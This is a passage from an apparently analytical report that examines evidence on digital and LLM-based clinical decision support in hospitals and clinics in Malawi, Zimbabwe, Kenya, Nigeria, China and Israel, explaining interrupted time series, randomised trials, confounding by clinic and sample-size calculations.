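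A Tanzanian study of a portable monitor that notifies staff of abnormal heart rates had more encouraging results. Hiroshima University's *Overseas Transfer of Japanese Medical Equipment and Technology* reports that 2.6% of the babies of 492 monitored women at four primary health facilities died, compared with 6.6% of the babies of 271 women who received standard care. But 27.6% of the monitored women had caesareans, compared with 10.3% of the others. Either the monitor led to many more caesareans or the two groups differed from the start. The university's summary doesn't mention random assignment.

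Newspaper claims about IMPALA, the vital-signs monitor for children, are weaker evidence than the Area 25 study because they don't include counts. iAfrica reports 40% to 51% fewer child deaths at two Malawian hospitals over 12 months. The head of the paediatric ward at Mangochi District Hospital recalled up to four deaths in a week or two before IMPALA and perhaps one now, which would be a fall of about 75%. Without the number of children admitted, we can't tell whether the monitor or a mild malaria season reduced deaths. The tool has also changed since the Zomba study, which described no live predictions. allAfrica's *Malawi* (2026) reports that it now warns nurses up to three hours before a child becomes critically ill.

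### Interrupted time series at Chinhoyi

Chinhoyi Provincial Hospital in Zimbabwe introduced Neotree in December 2020. *Impact and cost-effectiveness of Neotree* (Palmer, Chimhuya and colleagues, 2026) assessed the tool's effect on deaths with an interrupted time series. This method tracks the death rate at regular intervals, fits a line to the points from before the tool was introduced, and extends that line to forecast the death rate without it.

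Here is an invented example, in deaths per 1,000 babies admitted, with a tool that starts in quarter 5.

| Quarter | Observed | Forecast from quarters 1–4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | | |
| 2 | 190 | | |
| 3 | 180 | | |
| 4 | 170 | | |
| 5 | 150 | 160 | −10 |
| 6 | 138 | 150 | −12 |
| 7 | 126 | 140 | −14 |
| 8 | 114 | 130 | −16 |

The average rate fell by 29%, from 185 before the tool was introduced to 132 after. Not all of that fall can be attributed to the tool, because the rate was already dropping by 10 every quarter. If that trend had continued, the average would have been 145, and 132 is only 9% below that.

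The method describes the change with two numbers, an immediate drop of 10 (the level change) and an extra fall of 2 in each later quarter (the slope change). If *t* is the quarter and *D* is 0 before the start and 1 from then on, the observed rate is 210 − 10*t* − 10*D* − 2(*t* − 5)*D*. Where staff need time to learn a tool, the slope may change without a change in level. *Trends and interrupted time series analysis of congenital heart disease mortality* found this pattern in rural China after a programme for rural children began in 2010. Deaths had shown no trend before the programme and did not drop at once when it began, but they then fell by about 7% a year.

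The forecast depends on the earlier points, so one unusual quarter can change it substantially. If the rate in quarter 1 had been 170 instead of 200, the fitted line would be almost flat, the forecast average would be about 174, and the tool would seem to have cut deaths by 24%.

Palmer and colleagues used data on all babies admitted to the unit from March 2020 to October 2023. They estimated that the death rate after Neotree's introduction was 12% lower than it would otherwise have been (ratio 0.877, 95% confidence interval 0.541 to 1.423, *p* = 0.596). If 180 of every 1,000 babies would have died without the tool, this estimate implies 158 deaths with it, and the confidence interval runs from 97 to 256. The study therefore does not show that Neotree reduced deaths overall, and it does not rule out a large benefit or serious harm.

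The interval is wide partly because the unit is small. *Development and Pilot Implementation of Neotree*, a cost study, puts the hospital's deliveries at about 4,500 a year and the death rate in the newborn unit at 180 per 1,000 admissions. If the unit admits about 700 babies a year, it has an average of 10 or 11 deaths a month, and chance alone would make the monthly count vary between about 4 and 17.

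Palmer and colleagues found a much larger effect among babies weighing 1.5 to 2.5 kg, a group that Neotree particularly targets. The death rate in this group was 0.356 times the expected rate, a fall of 64%, with an interval from 0.127 to 1.002 (*p* = 0.051). This is promising but hard to reconcile with the overall result. If these babies accounted for more than about a fifth of expected deaths, the death rate among the others must have risen. The paper's favourable cost-effectiveness figures depend on assuming that the effect in this group is real.

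The baseline is the weakest part of the design. It covers only nine months, all during the pandemic, and the national nurses' strike took up nearly three of them. If the strike affected Chinhoyi as it did Harare, it would have distorted the trend line used for the forecast. There was no comparison hospital. Specialists were still revising Neotree's diagnostic rules in workshops in 2021 and 2022, so the tool may have changed after its introduction.

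UCL co-leads the Neotree project, and its web page *Neotree* lists "up to 50% drop in newborn deaths" among the benefits. The page does not specify which babies or which hospital this refers to. The overall estimate from Chinhoyi is 12%.

### Making the comparison stronger

A longer baseline is usually the cheapest improvement, because birth and death registers already exist on paper. Before the tool arrives, two people could copy out two or three years of monthly totals. Two years gives 24 data points and covers every season twice. The hospital should keep the paper register going for a while after the tool is introduced, so that deaths are counted the same way before and after.

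Studying rare outcomes takes even more time. Better care reduced deaths by 22% in the four-country study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, a hospital with Area 25's original death rate would need about 25,000 deliveries before and 25,000 after. At 8,000 deliveries a year, each period would last about three years. A smaller hospital will have to pool its data with other hospitals or measure more common outcomes, such as how many babies need resuscitation.

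A comparison hospital without the tool shows what would have happened anyway, provided that death rates at the two hospitals were following similar trends beforehand. Suppose deaths at a similar hospital in Lilongwe had fallen by 25% over the same months. Area 25's expected rate would then have been 8.6 per 1,000 instead of 11.4, and the fall to 2.0 would be a reduction of 77%, not 83%. The comparison would help account for a strike, a pandemic wave or a new national guideline, because these would affect both hospitals. It would not separate the effect of the software from that of the training that came with it, unless the second hospital received the training too.

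When several hospitals are going to get a tool anyway, they can start a few months apart, ideally in random order. If deaths fall in each hospital soon after its own start date, a national event is an unlikely cause. Neotree's expansion in Malawi could be studied this way. *Implementation Evaluation of a Digital Learning Health System Tool (Neotree) Across Networks* (Lemma and Heys, 2026) describes an evaluation in 11 linked facilities in Kasungu District, with results expected in late 2027. All 11 had joined by April 2026, so any comparison will have to use differences in their start dates, their own earlier records or facilities outside the network.

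The team should also choose its outcomes in advance and record them in a public registry. Neotree's registry entry, as copied by the website Syfrah, lists death rates among babies admitted to the newborn unit as a secondary outcome. Naming subgroups beforehand is just as important, because if a tool does nothing and the team tests five unrelated subgroups, there is a 23% chance that at least one will show a "significant" result.

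For a labour ward, the main outcome could be all stillbirths plus all deaths in the first week, including those of babies transferred to another hospital. Counting all stillbirths matters because a monitor can show that a baby died before the mother arrived, when staff might once have recorded the death as happening during labour. If the study counted only deaths during labour, this change in recording would look like a life saved. The study should also count caesareans and wound infections, since more monitoring is likely to mean more operations.

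Even a hospital that can do none of this can review the file on each death. Area 25 had 52 deaths in the year it studied, few enough for two doctors to review in a week or so. For each death before the launch, they could judge whether an alert would have come in time for someone to act. For each death afterwards, they could check whether the woman was on a monitor, whether an alert appeared and how long staff took to respond.

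## Randomised and paired comparisons of assisted care

Comparing patients treated with and without the assistant at the same clinics in the same weeks prevents events such as a nurses' strike or a bad malaria season from distorting the results. Three studies of LLM advice, all in outpatient care in Kenya and Nigeria, made such comparisons, and their main results seem to conflict.

| Study | Comparison | Who judged | Result |
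|---|---|---|---|
| *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* | Clinicians with and without AI Consult version 2 | Physicians reading the notes | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors |
| Agweyu and colleagues | The same, in a cluster-randomised trial | Physicians judging what happened to patients within 14 days | No significant difference |
| Abaluck and colleagues | One health worker's plan before and after LLM advice | Doctors who saw the same patients, laboratory tests, and physicians reading the notes | Clear improvement only according to the readers of notes |

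### Fewer errors in Penda's notes

In early 2025, Penda gave AI Consult version 2 to a random half of the clinicians in each of its 15 Nairobi clinics. After some staff left, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* reports 39,849 visits in total, but the two groups' visits, 20,589 and 18,990, add up to 39,579.

OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits. They read only the notes and knew nothing about the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, counting a 1 or 2 as an error. The table covers the main period, from March. Its error rates are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits per avoided error, which was 18 for diagnosis and 14 for treatment.

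| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

By this standard, 57% of visits without the tool included a treatment error. But when Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 4.3% of those treated without the tool did not feel better, compared with 3.8% of those treated with it. This difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.234), and fewer than 40% of patients answered. Treatment errors were probably much more common than poor recovery because many illnesses in primary care pass whatever the clinician does, and because reviewers could mark down treatment for faults that seldom affect recovery within a week, such as missing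 advice to the patient.

Among patients whom reviewers judged to have received an unsuitable medicine, 7.9% reported seeking more care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those given only suitable medicines. Some of the second group had probably come expecting an antibiotic and went to look for one. A hospital that counted not seeking care elsewhere as a success would therefore reward unnecessary prescriptions.

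Clinicians with the tool also spent longer on each visit, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0, which may explain some of the improvement. It probably does not explain all of it, because Penda and OpenAI still found fewer treatment errors with the tool when they compared visits of equal length.

### Treatment failure in the Kenyan trial

The trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the rollout study ended. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Two of the investigators hold stock options in Penda, but people outside the company collected and judged the main outcome.

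That outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as having failed if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem, ranging from an unsuitable prescription to death. Two family physicians who did not know the patient's group judged each event reported in the follow-up calls, and a third decided if they could not agree.

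The analysis was by intention to treat, which means counting all participants in the group they were randomly assigned to. An officer assigned to the tool who ignored every alert still counted as assisted. This method estimates the effect of giving staff the tool, which is what a manager wants to know, rather than the effect if they all followed its alerts. It also keeps the comparison fair, because officers who ignore alerts may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

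The team did not apply the principle in full. According to the methods section, the analysis kept visits in which an officer from the other group took over. But Agweyu and colleagues' flow diagram shows that the team removed 306 visits involving officers from both groups before the analysis. The team also excluded 254 visits involving several officers from one group, visits to officers who had not consented, and a few visits without a matching record. In total, the exclusions removed 11% of the 10,591 patients who had agreed to take part.

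Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The odds of failure, meaning failures divided by non-failures, were 102/4,591 with the tool and 94/4,560 without it. Their ratio is 1.08, and a ratio above 1 means more failures with the tool. The trial's published odds ratio, adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, is 0.77, which means about 23% lower odds of failure with the tool. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, which includes 1, so the trial does not show that the tool helped.

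### How adjustment reversed the direction

The reversal most likely arose because the two groups had different proportions of patients from each clinic. Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, supplied 23% of the assisted patients but only 9% of the unassisted ones. Pipeline supplied 2% of the assisted patients and 13% of the unassisted ones. At Kawangware, 329 of 353 patients saw an officer with the tool. In the earlier rollout, Penda had split each clinic's staff in half. For the trial, the statistician assigned officers in blocks of four, six or eight, apparently without balancing the groups within each clinic.

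Here is an invented example with two clinics, in which the assistant prevents a quarter of the failures in each.

| | Failures without the assistant | Failures with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 90 of 3,000 (3%) |
| Clinic B, with healthier patients | 24 of 3,000 (0.8%) | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) |
| Both clinics | 64 of 4,000 (1.6%) | 96 of 4,000 (2.4%) |

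The assistant looks harmful in the total because most assisted patients came from the clinic with sicker patients. An adjusted analysis, which compares patients within each clinic and then combines the results, shows the benefit.

In the real trial, the Zimmerman clinic could account for the whole reversal only if about 7% of its patients would have had a treatment failure without the tool, compared with about 1.5% elsewhere. Such a large difference is unlikely, so several clinics probably contributed. The adjustment for officers may matter too, because one busy officer with many failures affects the adjusted figure less than the raw one. Agweyu and colleagues have promised to release the patient-level data within a year of publication. Failure rates for each clinic and group would show what caused the reversal.

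The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but the result is less solid because adjustment changed its direction. The estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but this adds little reassurance. The statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the 14 results are not independent.

### How many patients a trial needs

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. For unrelated patients, the number needed in each group is about

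7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The figure 7.85 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the fall is real. With 0.02 and 0.01, the formula gives about 2,316 patients per group.

However, patients of the same officer tend to have similar outcomes because they share a clinic, a neighbourhood and that officer's habits, so each extra patient adds less information. To make up for this, the sample size is multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of patients per officer and *ρ* is a measure from 0 to 1 of how similar their outcomes are. The team assumed a design effect of 1.5, which raises the sample from 2,316 patients per group to about 3,470. Allowing for the loss of 10% of patients raises it to about 3,860 per group, or 7,700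 in all. The team set a target of 9,000.

The assumption that a warning system could halve treatment failures was optimistic. The table uses the same formula, design effect and losses for other outcomes and smaller reductions.

| Outcome | Fall to detect | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment errors in the notes | 56.6% to 49.4%, as in the rollout | 2,500 |
| Treatment failure | 2% to 1% | 7,700 |
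| Treatment failure | 2% to 1.5% | 36,000 |
| Treatment failure | 2% to 1.74% | 142,000 |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.37% to 0.26% | 135,000 |

If the tool prevented a quarter of failures, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of finding a significant result. If failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors did in the rollout, a trial would need 142,000 patients to detect the difference. The Kenyan results therefore do not contradict each other, because a trial of 10,000 patients was too small to detect a reduction of the size that the reviewers found in errors. The trial made a halving of failures unlikely, since the lower limit of the confidence interval was 0.55.

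NPR quotes Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, as saying that about 139,000 people would be needed to detect a meaningful difference. The trial's paper estimates that more than 100,000 would be needed to study hospital admissions and deaths. After the safety board's first meeting, PATH hired two independent academics to work out how much larger the trial would have to be to study those events. Because of their estimate, the organisers decided not to extend the trial.

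Recruiting more patients from the same officers would not have worked either. With 90 patients per officer, a design effect of 1.5 means that *ρ* is about 0.0056. The 103 officers can therefore provide no more information than about 18,000 independent patients (103 divided by 0.0056), however many patients each officer sees. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% takes about 21,600. With 90 patients per officer, that would require about 400 officers, far more than Penda employs.

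### Better notes but the same prescriptions

The trial's family physicians also rated the notes of 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.7 times as great for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. All three differences were very unlikely to be due to chance.

But Agweyu and colleagues found almost no differences in the particular decisions they examined. Among patients with a temperature of 38°C or more, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. Officers with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they assessed, and officers without it in 5.5%. Malnutrition diagnoses in young children were also similar (38% and 36%). These groups are small, and the tool may have improved decisions that the researchers did not measure. Still, a large improvement in care would probably have shown up in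 at least one of these common problems.

The trial may have understated the tool's effect. Officers from both groups worked side by side and could pass on what they had learned. The eligibility rules did not exclude officers who had used the tool in the rollout, so some of the control group had probably used it until the week before the trial. During that rollout, clinicians with the tool learned to avoid some mistakes before any red alert appeared. Penda also audits its clinicians' work regularly, which leaves less to improve than in most public clinics.

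### Two plans for the same patient in Kano

Abaluck and colleagues avoided the problem of uneven groups by comparing two plans for one patient. They worked in two private clinics in Kano, northern Nigeria, from January to May 2025, with 21 community health extension workers. These workers have a three-year diploma and, in understaffed public clinics, may be the only people providing care. Each of the 660 visits followed the same steps:

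1. The health worker examined the patient and wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and medicines, including what to prescribe if a test came back positive.
2. The EMR sent the plan to an LLM, which returned short feedback, and the worker could revise the plan.
3. A doctor examined the patient afresh and decided on the actual treatment.
4. Research staff offered patients with relevant symptoms any tests for malaria, urinary tract infection or anaemia that the doctor had not ordered. The results came after the visit, so they could not influence the doctor's decisions.
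5. That evening or the next day, the doctor rated both of the worker's plans, labelled A and B in random order.

The LLM was OpenAI's o1-mini, according to the study's registry entry, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck et al., 2026). Because every patient has a plan of each kind, differences between clinics, workers or patients cannot bias the comparison. The design needs hundreds of patients instead of tens of thousands, but it cannot measure recovery because nobody treated a patient according to either plan.

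A software error initially labelled the unassisted plan A every time. The team corrected it on 25 February and discarded the doctors' ratings from before that date, leaving 491 patients, about 450 of whom had complete ratings.

In response to the LLM's advice, the workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the tests for 33%. After 95% of visits, they reported that the LLM had helped them give better care. The doctors who had seen the same patients found little difference between the workers' first and revised plans, with errors in 64% of the first plans and 63% of the revised ones. They considered both plans equally harmful or harmless in about half the cases, and in the rest they judged the first plan more harmful about as often as the revised one.

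The share of plans that left out a necessary medicine fell slightly, by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, and the share missing care instructions fell by 2.2 points from 41%. Tests that the doctors considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. The most harmful plans may also have become rarer, by about one per 100 patients, but this could be chance. If the reduction is real, it matters more than the average changes, because a safety check is meant to prevent occasional disasters.

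The laboratory results do not depend on anyone's opinion of a plan. In this table, patients without symptoms count as not having the condition.

| | Malaria | Urinary tract infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 15 | 15 | 49 |
| Of these, tested under the first plan | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| Tested under the revised plan | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Tested by the doctor | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Patients without the condition | 560 | 339 | 400 |
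| Of these, tested under the first plan | 300 | 25 | 37 |
| Tested under the revised plan | 278 | 38 | 60 |
| Tested by the doctor | 129 | 11 | 16 |

The advice removed some unnecessary malaria tests, which was useful in the dry season, when few patients have malaria. It also added 27 anaemia tests, but only one was positive, a lower share than the 11% among all the patients screened. Workers missed about nine in ten cases of anaemia with or without the LLM, and so did doctors. The share of patients who would have received the wrong treatment for any of the three conditions hardly changed from 7.4%.

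For one malaria patient, the LLM rightly advised the worker to make sure the test was positive before starting treatment, but the worker deleted the test from the plan and kept the medicine.

### Choosing between good and bad advice

The LLM made an average of 3.8 recommendations per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used another LLM, GPT-5, to classify whether each would bring the worker's plan closer to the doctor's. About 53% would have done so, 35% would have moved the plan further away, and the rest would have done neither.

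Workers followed 37% of the recommendations that brought the plan closer to the doctor's and 34% of those that moved it further away, which is little better than choosing at random. For laboratory tests, most of the advice they followed moved the plan further from the doctor's.

Training had not solved the problem, even though the Nigerian workers had learned to treat the feedback as possibly wrong and to adopt only what they agreed with. A warning alone is evidently not enough for someone who lacks the knowledge to judge the advice. Chanda and colleagues, by contrast, tested physicians on dermatology questions without warning them that some of the LLM's answers were incorrect, and the physicians too often replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

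This measure treats one doctor's plan as correct, so some advice that moved away from it may have been good. Even so, workers' satisfaction is a poor guide to the quality of the advice. They reported an LLM error after only 0.5% of visits, but when they left the study, 10 of the 18 who answered agreed that the LLM's advice sometimes contained errors. Reporting an error required a written explanation, which probably discouraged workers from doing so.

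Poor information explains a small part of the problem. Abaluck and colleagues replaced the worker's description of each patient with the doctor's and asked the LLM for advice again. Its recommendations about tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that moved the plan away from the doctor's.

### Why readers of notes see more benefit

The team also asked three academic physicians in Kano to read the notes of 59 patients whose first plan the on-site doctor had rated very harmful, or whose rating had changed greatly after the advice. Two of the physicians read each patient's notes, without knowing which plan the LLM had influenced. The table compares their ratings with those of the on-site doctors for the same patients.

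| Effect of LLM advice, in percentage points | Academic readers | On-site doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with an error | −16 | −4 |
| Plans that could cause short-term harm | −13 | −5 |
| Plans that could cause long-term harm | −8 | −7 |
| Preference for the assisted plan as less harmful | +25 | −7 |

All of the readers' figures are statistically significant, but none of the on-site doctors' figures are. With 59 patients, the size of the gap between the two groups is uncertain, but they clearly disagreed about which plan was better.

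High blood pressure seems to account for much of the disagreement. The team had told the LLM to raise it only when there were signs of severe heart disease, yet the published example of its feedback begins with a reading of 163/107 and recommends starting or adjusting treatment if the pressure stays high. The academic readers valued such advice more than the on-site doctors did. They may have been right, as they had more training and untreated high blood pressure causes strokes years later, but the on-site doctors may also have been right if they knew that a patient who had come about a painful leg would not take tablets for life. The study cannot determine which group was right, so agreement with the on-site doctor does not establish that care was good.

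Reviewers who judge care from notes cannot tell whether a fuller note reflects a better examination or only better writing, and this weakness also affects the Kenyan results. At the end of Penda's rollout, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. In the trial, officers could copy parts of the LLM's suggestions into the record, so the reviewers may partly have been grading the LLM's text.

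When an assistant checks notes, staff also learn to write what it checks for. In Penda's rollout, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ratings of the visits showed 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool, while physicians' ratings showed 13% fewer. The Penda and OpenAI team suggests Goodhart's law as one explanation for the gap, meaning that a measure becomes less reliable once people work towards it. One OpenAI LLM had advised the clinicians, and another rated their notes.

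Reviewers in the Kenyan rollout study also found fewer wrong main diagnoses and unsuitable medicines, which suggests that decisions improved as well as records. The studies differ in other ways too. Penda had coached its clinicians for weeks and used GPT-4o in a system that checked each step, while the workers in Kano received one round of comments from o1-mini on a finished plan. Penda's clinical officers may also be better than the Kano workers at judging advice. Newer LLMs would probably give better advice than GPT-4o or o1-mini, but they would not make workers better at recognising advice that is still wrong.

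The studies suggest that LLM advice reliably improves notes and probably prevents some mistakes in decisions. Its effect on patients like those at these clinics is either small or absent. When a study reports only ratings of notes, a hospital should expect a smaller benefit to patients.

### Which outcome suits a general assistant

An assistant that comments on every kind of illness has no obvious outcome to measure, unlike a drug for high blood pressure. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a balance between outcomes that researchers can clearly attribute to the LLM and those that matter more to patients, such as deaths, but have many other causes.

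Every measure in these studies has a weakness. Deaths and hospital admissions are too rare in primary care to compare reliably. Measures for one disease involve too few patients, as the trial's results on malnutrition and antibiotics show. Treatment failure covers every illness, but it counts both a return visit for a cough and a death, so an increase in one could hide a fall in the other. Reviewers' ratings of notes provide enough data at low cost, but they can improve without any change in care.

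Some events fall between these. They happen often, matter to patients and do not depend on the quality of the notes. For the Pakistani antenatal clinic, one might be the share of women with a confirmed blood pressure above 140/90 who receive the right treatment the same day. A research nurse would measure every woman's pressure again, whatever the staff had written. For a ward, it might be the time between a dangerous monitor reading and a doctor's arrival. These are still process measures, so the team has to choose actions that other research has shown to save lives.

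Limiting the study to high-risk patients also reduces the sample size needed. If 20% of patients have a bad outcome without the tool, detecting a fall to 15% takes about 3,000 patients under the trial's assumptions, compared with 36,000 for the same relative fall from 2% to 1.5%. The team should still record deaths and transfers among all patients to check for harm, but should not expect those counts to show a benefit.

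### Carrying the designs over to a ward

Hospital patients are sicker than those in Penda's clinics, which makes bad outcomes easier to study. But the Kenyan trial randomised individual officers along with all of their patients, and ward patients rarely have a single officer because they pass to a new one at every shift. The trial excluded 560 visits that involved more than one officer, and the same rule would exclude almost every inpatient.

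The alternative is to randomise whole units, but the design effect then becomes a serious problem. In newborn units where 18% of babies die, as at Chinhoyi in Zimbabwe, a trial would need about 1,025 babies per group to detect a fall of a quarter, to 13.5%, if the babies' outcomes were independent. If each unit contributes 340 babies and *ρ* is 0.01, the design effect is 4.4. With an allowance for 10% losses, the trial would need about 10,000 babies in 30 units. A ministry of health could organise this. It should pair similar units before randomising them, to avoid groups as uneven as those in the Kenyan trial.

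A single hospital could instead randomise patients to have their less serious warnings shown or hidden. Staff would always see the serious warnings. Every nurse and doctor would see the same screen for a given patient, so handovers would not distort the comparison. This would show whether the less serious warnings change care enough to justify the interruption. However, staff may apply what they learn from a warning about one patient to the next, which would make the benefit look smaller than it is.

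The paired design from Kano is the most practical for a hospital with one or two spare hours a day. A junior doctor or nurse would write an admission plan, read the assistant's advice and revise the plan. A senior doctor would examine the patient and decide on the treatment without seeing either plan, then rate both plans later. In many hospitals a senior doctor sees new patients anyway, so the extra work is mainly the rating. At two patients a day, the study would reach 200 patients in just over three months. Judging by the precision of the Kano results, 200 patients would be enough to detect a fall of about seven percentage points in the share of plans with an error.

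The senior doctor must see the patient soon after the first plan, because the patient's condition may change. Patients who need immediate treatment should not be enrolled. For some conditions, every patient in the study should have a laboratory test, even if their plan doesn't include it. Many hospitals could afford haemoglobin and malaria tests. A doctor from outside the hospital could also read a sample of the notes and discuss any large disagreements with the senior doctor.

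The paired design cannot test anything that develops over days, such as whether an alert about a child's breathing brings help sooner at night. The person writing the plan also knows that a senior doctor will treat the patient, so they may accept advice more casually than they would if alone on the ward.

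## How pilots in poor and rich countries differ, and what it takes to keep a system running

Managers in poorer hospitals also read about assistants in hospitals with electronic records and plenty of specialists. Two examples from 2026 are an orthopaedic department in Shanghai, where an assistant seemed to save a great deal of work, and an emergency department in Israel, where doctors gradually stopped using one. How far these results apply to a hospital in Malawi or Pakistan depends on what the Shanghai and Israeli hospitals had before the software arrived.

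### An assistant that fetches the records itself

OrthoPilot, an assistant for bone and joint care, runs inside the information system of Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai. It finds the patient's scans, laboratory results, pathology reports and orders, searches guidelines and medical literature, then proposes a diagnosis or plan. Li, Zhang and colleagues built it on 21 years of records from 183,472 patients (*Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care*, 2026). From September 2025 to April 2026, they randomly assigned 8,240 inpatients to care with or without it.

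Patients in the assisted group went home sooner, and the hospital treated 13.06 patients per bed in that group over the eight months, 9.7% more than the 11.90 in the other group. Doctors rated the mental demand of their work at 49 out of 100, compared with 65 in the other group, and nurses reported spending less time on documentation. With the assistant, 66% of patients were satisfied with the amount of information they received, compared with 56% without it.

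The number of patients per bed is hard to interpret because it depends on how the team divided beds between two groups of patients in the same department. If patients were randomly split into equal groups of about 4,120, one group had about 346 beds, at 11.90 patients per bed, and the other had about 315, at 13.06. Doctors also knew which patients had the assistant and may have discharged them sooner because of it. The trial measured hospital efficiency, doctors' workload, nurses' work and patients' experience, but not whether patients recovered better.

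Although Ruijin is in an LMIC, it has little in common with a district hospital that keeps paper files. The model is small enough to run on a hospital's own server, but the 21 years of electronic records would be much harder to obtain.

### Four weeks in an Israeli emergency department

SHAKED combines several LLMs to suggest diagnoses and treatments for emergency patients. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (Nature Medicine, 2026) tested it for four weeks. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) places the system at Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa. A registry entry copied by Syfrah describes a study in the same emergency department of an LLM assistant that uses the hospital's electronic records.

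*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study of 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the assistant. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled answers appropriate, although with a sample of that size the true share of inappropriate answers could be as high as 5%. The team detected no harm to patients. Patients stayed 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with the assistant, but the difference could be chance (*p* = 0.077). Doctors' use of the assistant fell from 68% to 30%.

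Use also dropped during each shift. Each additional hour at work cut the odds that a doctor would open the assistant by 28%. For example, a doctor who opens it for 60% of patients in the first hour (odds of 1.5) would open it for about 29% four hours later (odds of 1.5 × 0.72⁴, or about 0.40).

Tiredness can explain why doctors use the assistant less at the end of a shift. Yesil also blames it for the fall in use from week to week, but shifts were presumably no longer in the fourth week than in the first, so that fall needs another explanation. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have found that the assistant rarely added to what they knew. They kept using it where it saved effort, and the odds of use were almost three times as high when a patient needed a radiology consultation.

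Other short hospital pilots had mixed results. In *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine*, the typical user went from 2.0 prompts per working day to 1.5, but only 17 people answered the final survey, and they were not all the same people as at the start. In *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, 18 of 28 senior doctors used the assistant daily for a month and five gave up after first trying it. Senior doctors in the Pakistan maternity pilot were much less keen, probably because their app asked them questions, while the health-record assistant searched existing documents for its users.

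Use of the first version of AI Consult in Kenya rose steeply over eight months, so use does not always decline. Clinical officers may have had more reason than specialists to keep using it, and Penda's managers also had longer to improve the tool. A four-week pilot is too short to show where use will settle. Three months is a safer minimum, with use plotted by week and by hour of the shift.

SHAKED's developers report much larger effects than the study found. According to a July 2026 Ynetnews article, they say six months of use shortened the time to admit patients by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes. The software may have improved since the study, but the article mentions no comparison group. The study had one, so its smaller effects are the better guide for now.

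### Comparing like with like

The table sets the two studies beside the main LLM pilots from Pakistan and Kenya.

| | Pakistan maternity pilot | AI Consult trial, Kenya | SHAKED, Israel | OrthoPilot, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility | Not-for-profit hospital, outpatients | 16 private clinics | Specialist hospital, emergency department | University hospital, inpatients |
| Records before the tool | Paper card kept by the patient | Electronic | Electronic | Electronic, from 2004 |
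| Users | Doctors and nurses of every grade | Clinical officers | Emergency doctors | Orthopaedic doctors |
| Source of patient information | Dictation and typing | Typed notes | Electronic record | Scans, test results and orders that the tool fetches |
| Length | 7 months | 12 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 months |
| Size | 544 records | 9,691 patients | 1,138 patients | 8,240 patients |
| Source of results for patients | None collected | Telephone calls | Length of stay in the department | Administrative records and questionnaires |

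The state of the records probably matters most. At Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai, the assistant gathered information that the hospital already held, which reduced doctors' work. In Pakistan, there was nothing to gather, so staff had to create an electronic record in addition to the paper one. The time saved at Ruijin therefore does not predict the time saved in a hospital with paper files, where an assistant is likely to add work at first.

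The alternative to the assistant also differs between rich and poor countries. Agweyu and colleagues give about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A doctor in Haifa who ignores the assistant can ask a specialist down the corridor. A clinical officer on a night shift in a rural hospital may have nobody to ask. Even mediocre advice could then be better than none, but nobody would be there to catch a mistake.

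Trials in rich countries are further complicated because staff in the control group may already be using AI. According to PATH, over half of clinicians in well-resourced settings report using AI tools. If some doctors in the control group consult a chatbot on their own phones, the trial partly compares a hospital assistant with a general one, and the difference between the groups shrinks. New trials in any country should ask the control group about their AI use.

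An assistant can give worse advice in some languages than in others. PATH cites tests in which GPT-4o scored 12 to 20 percentage points lower on medical reasoning in African and South Asian languages than in English. In the Rwandan test, however, most models did almost as well in Kinyarwanda as in English. The tests measured different things and used models that are now old, so neither gives a reliable estimate of how much worse a new assistant would do in another language.

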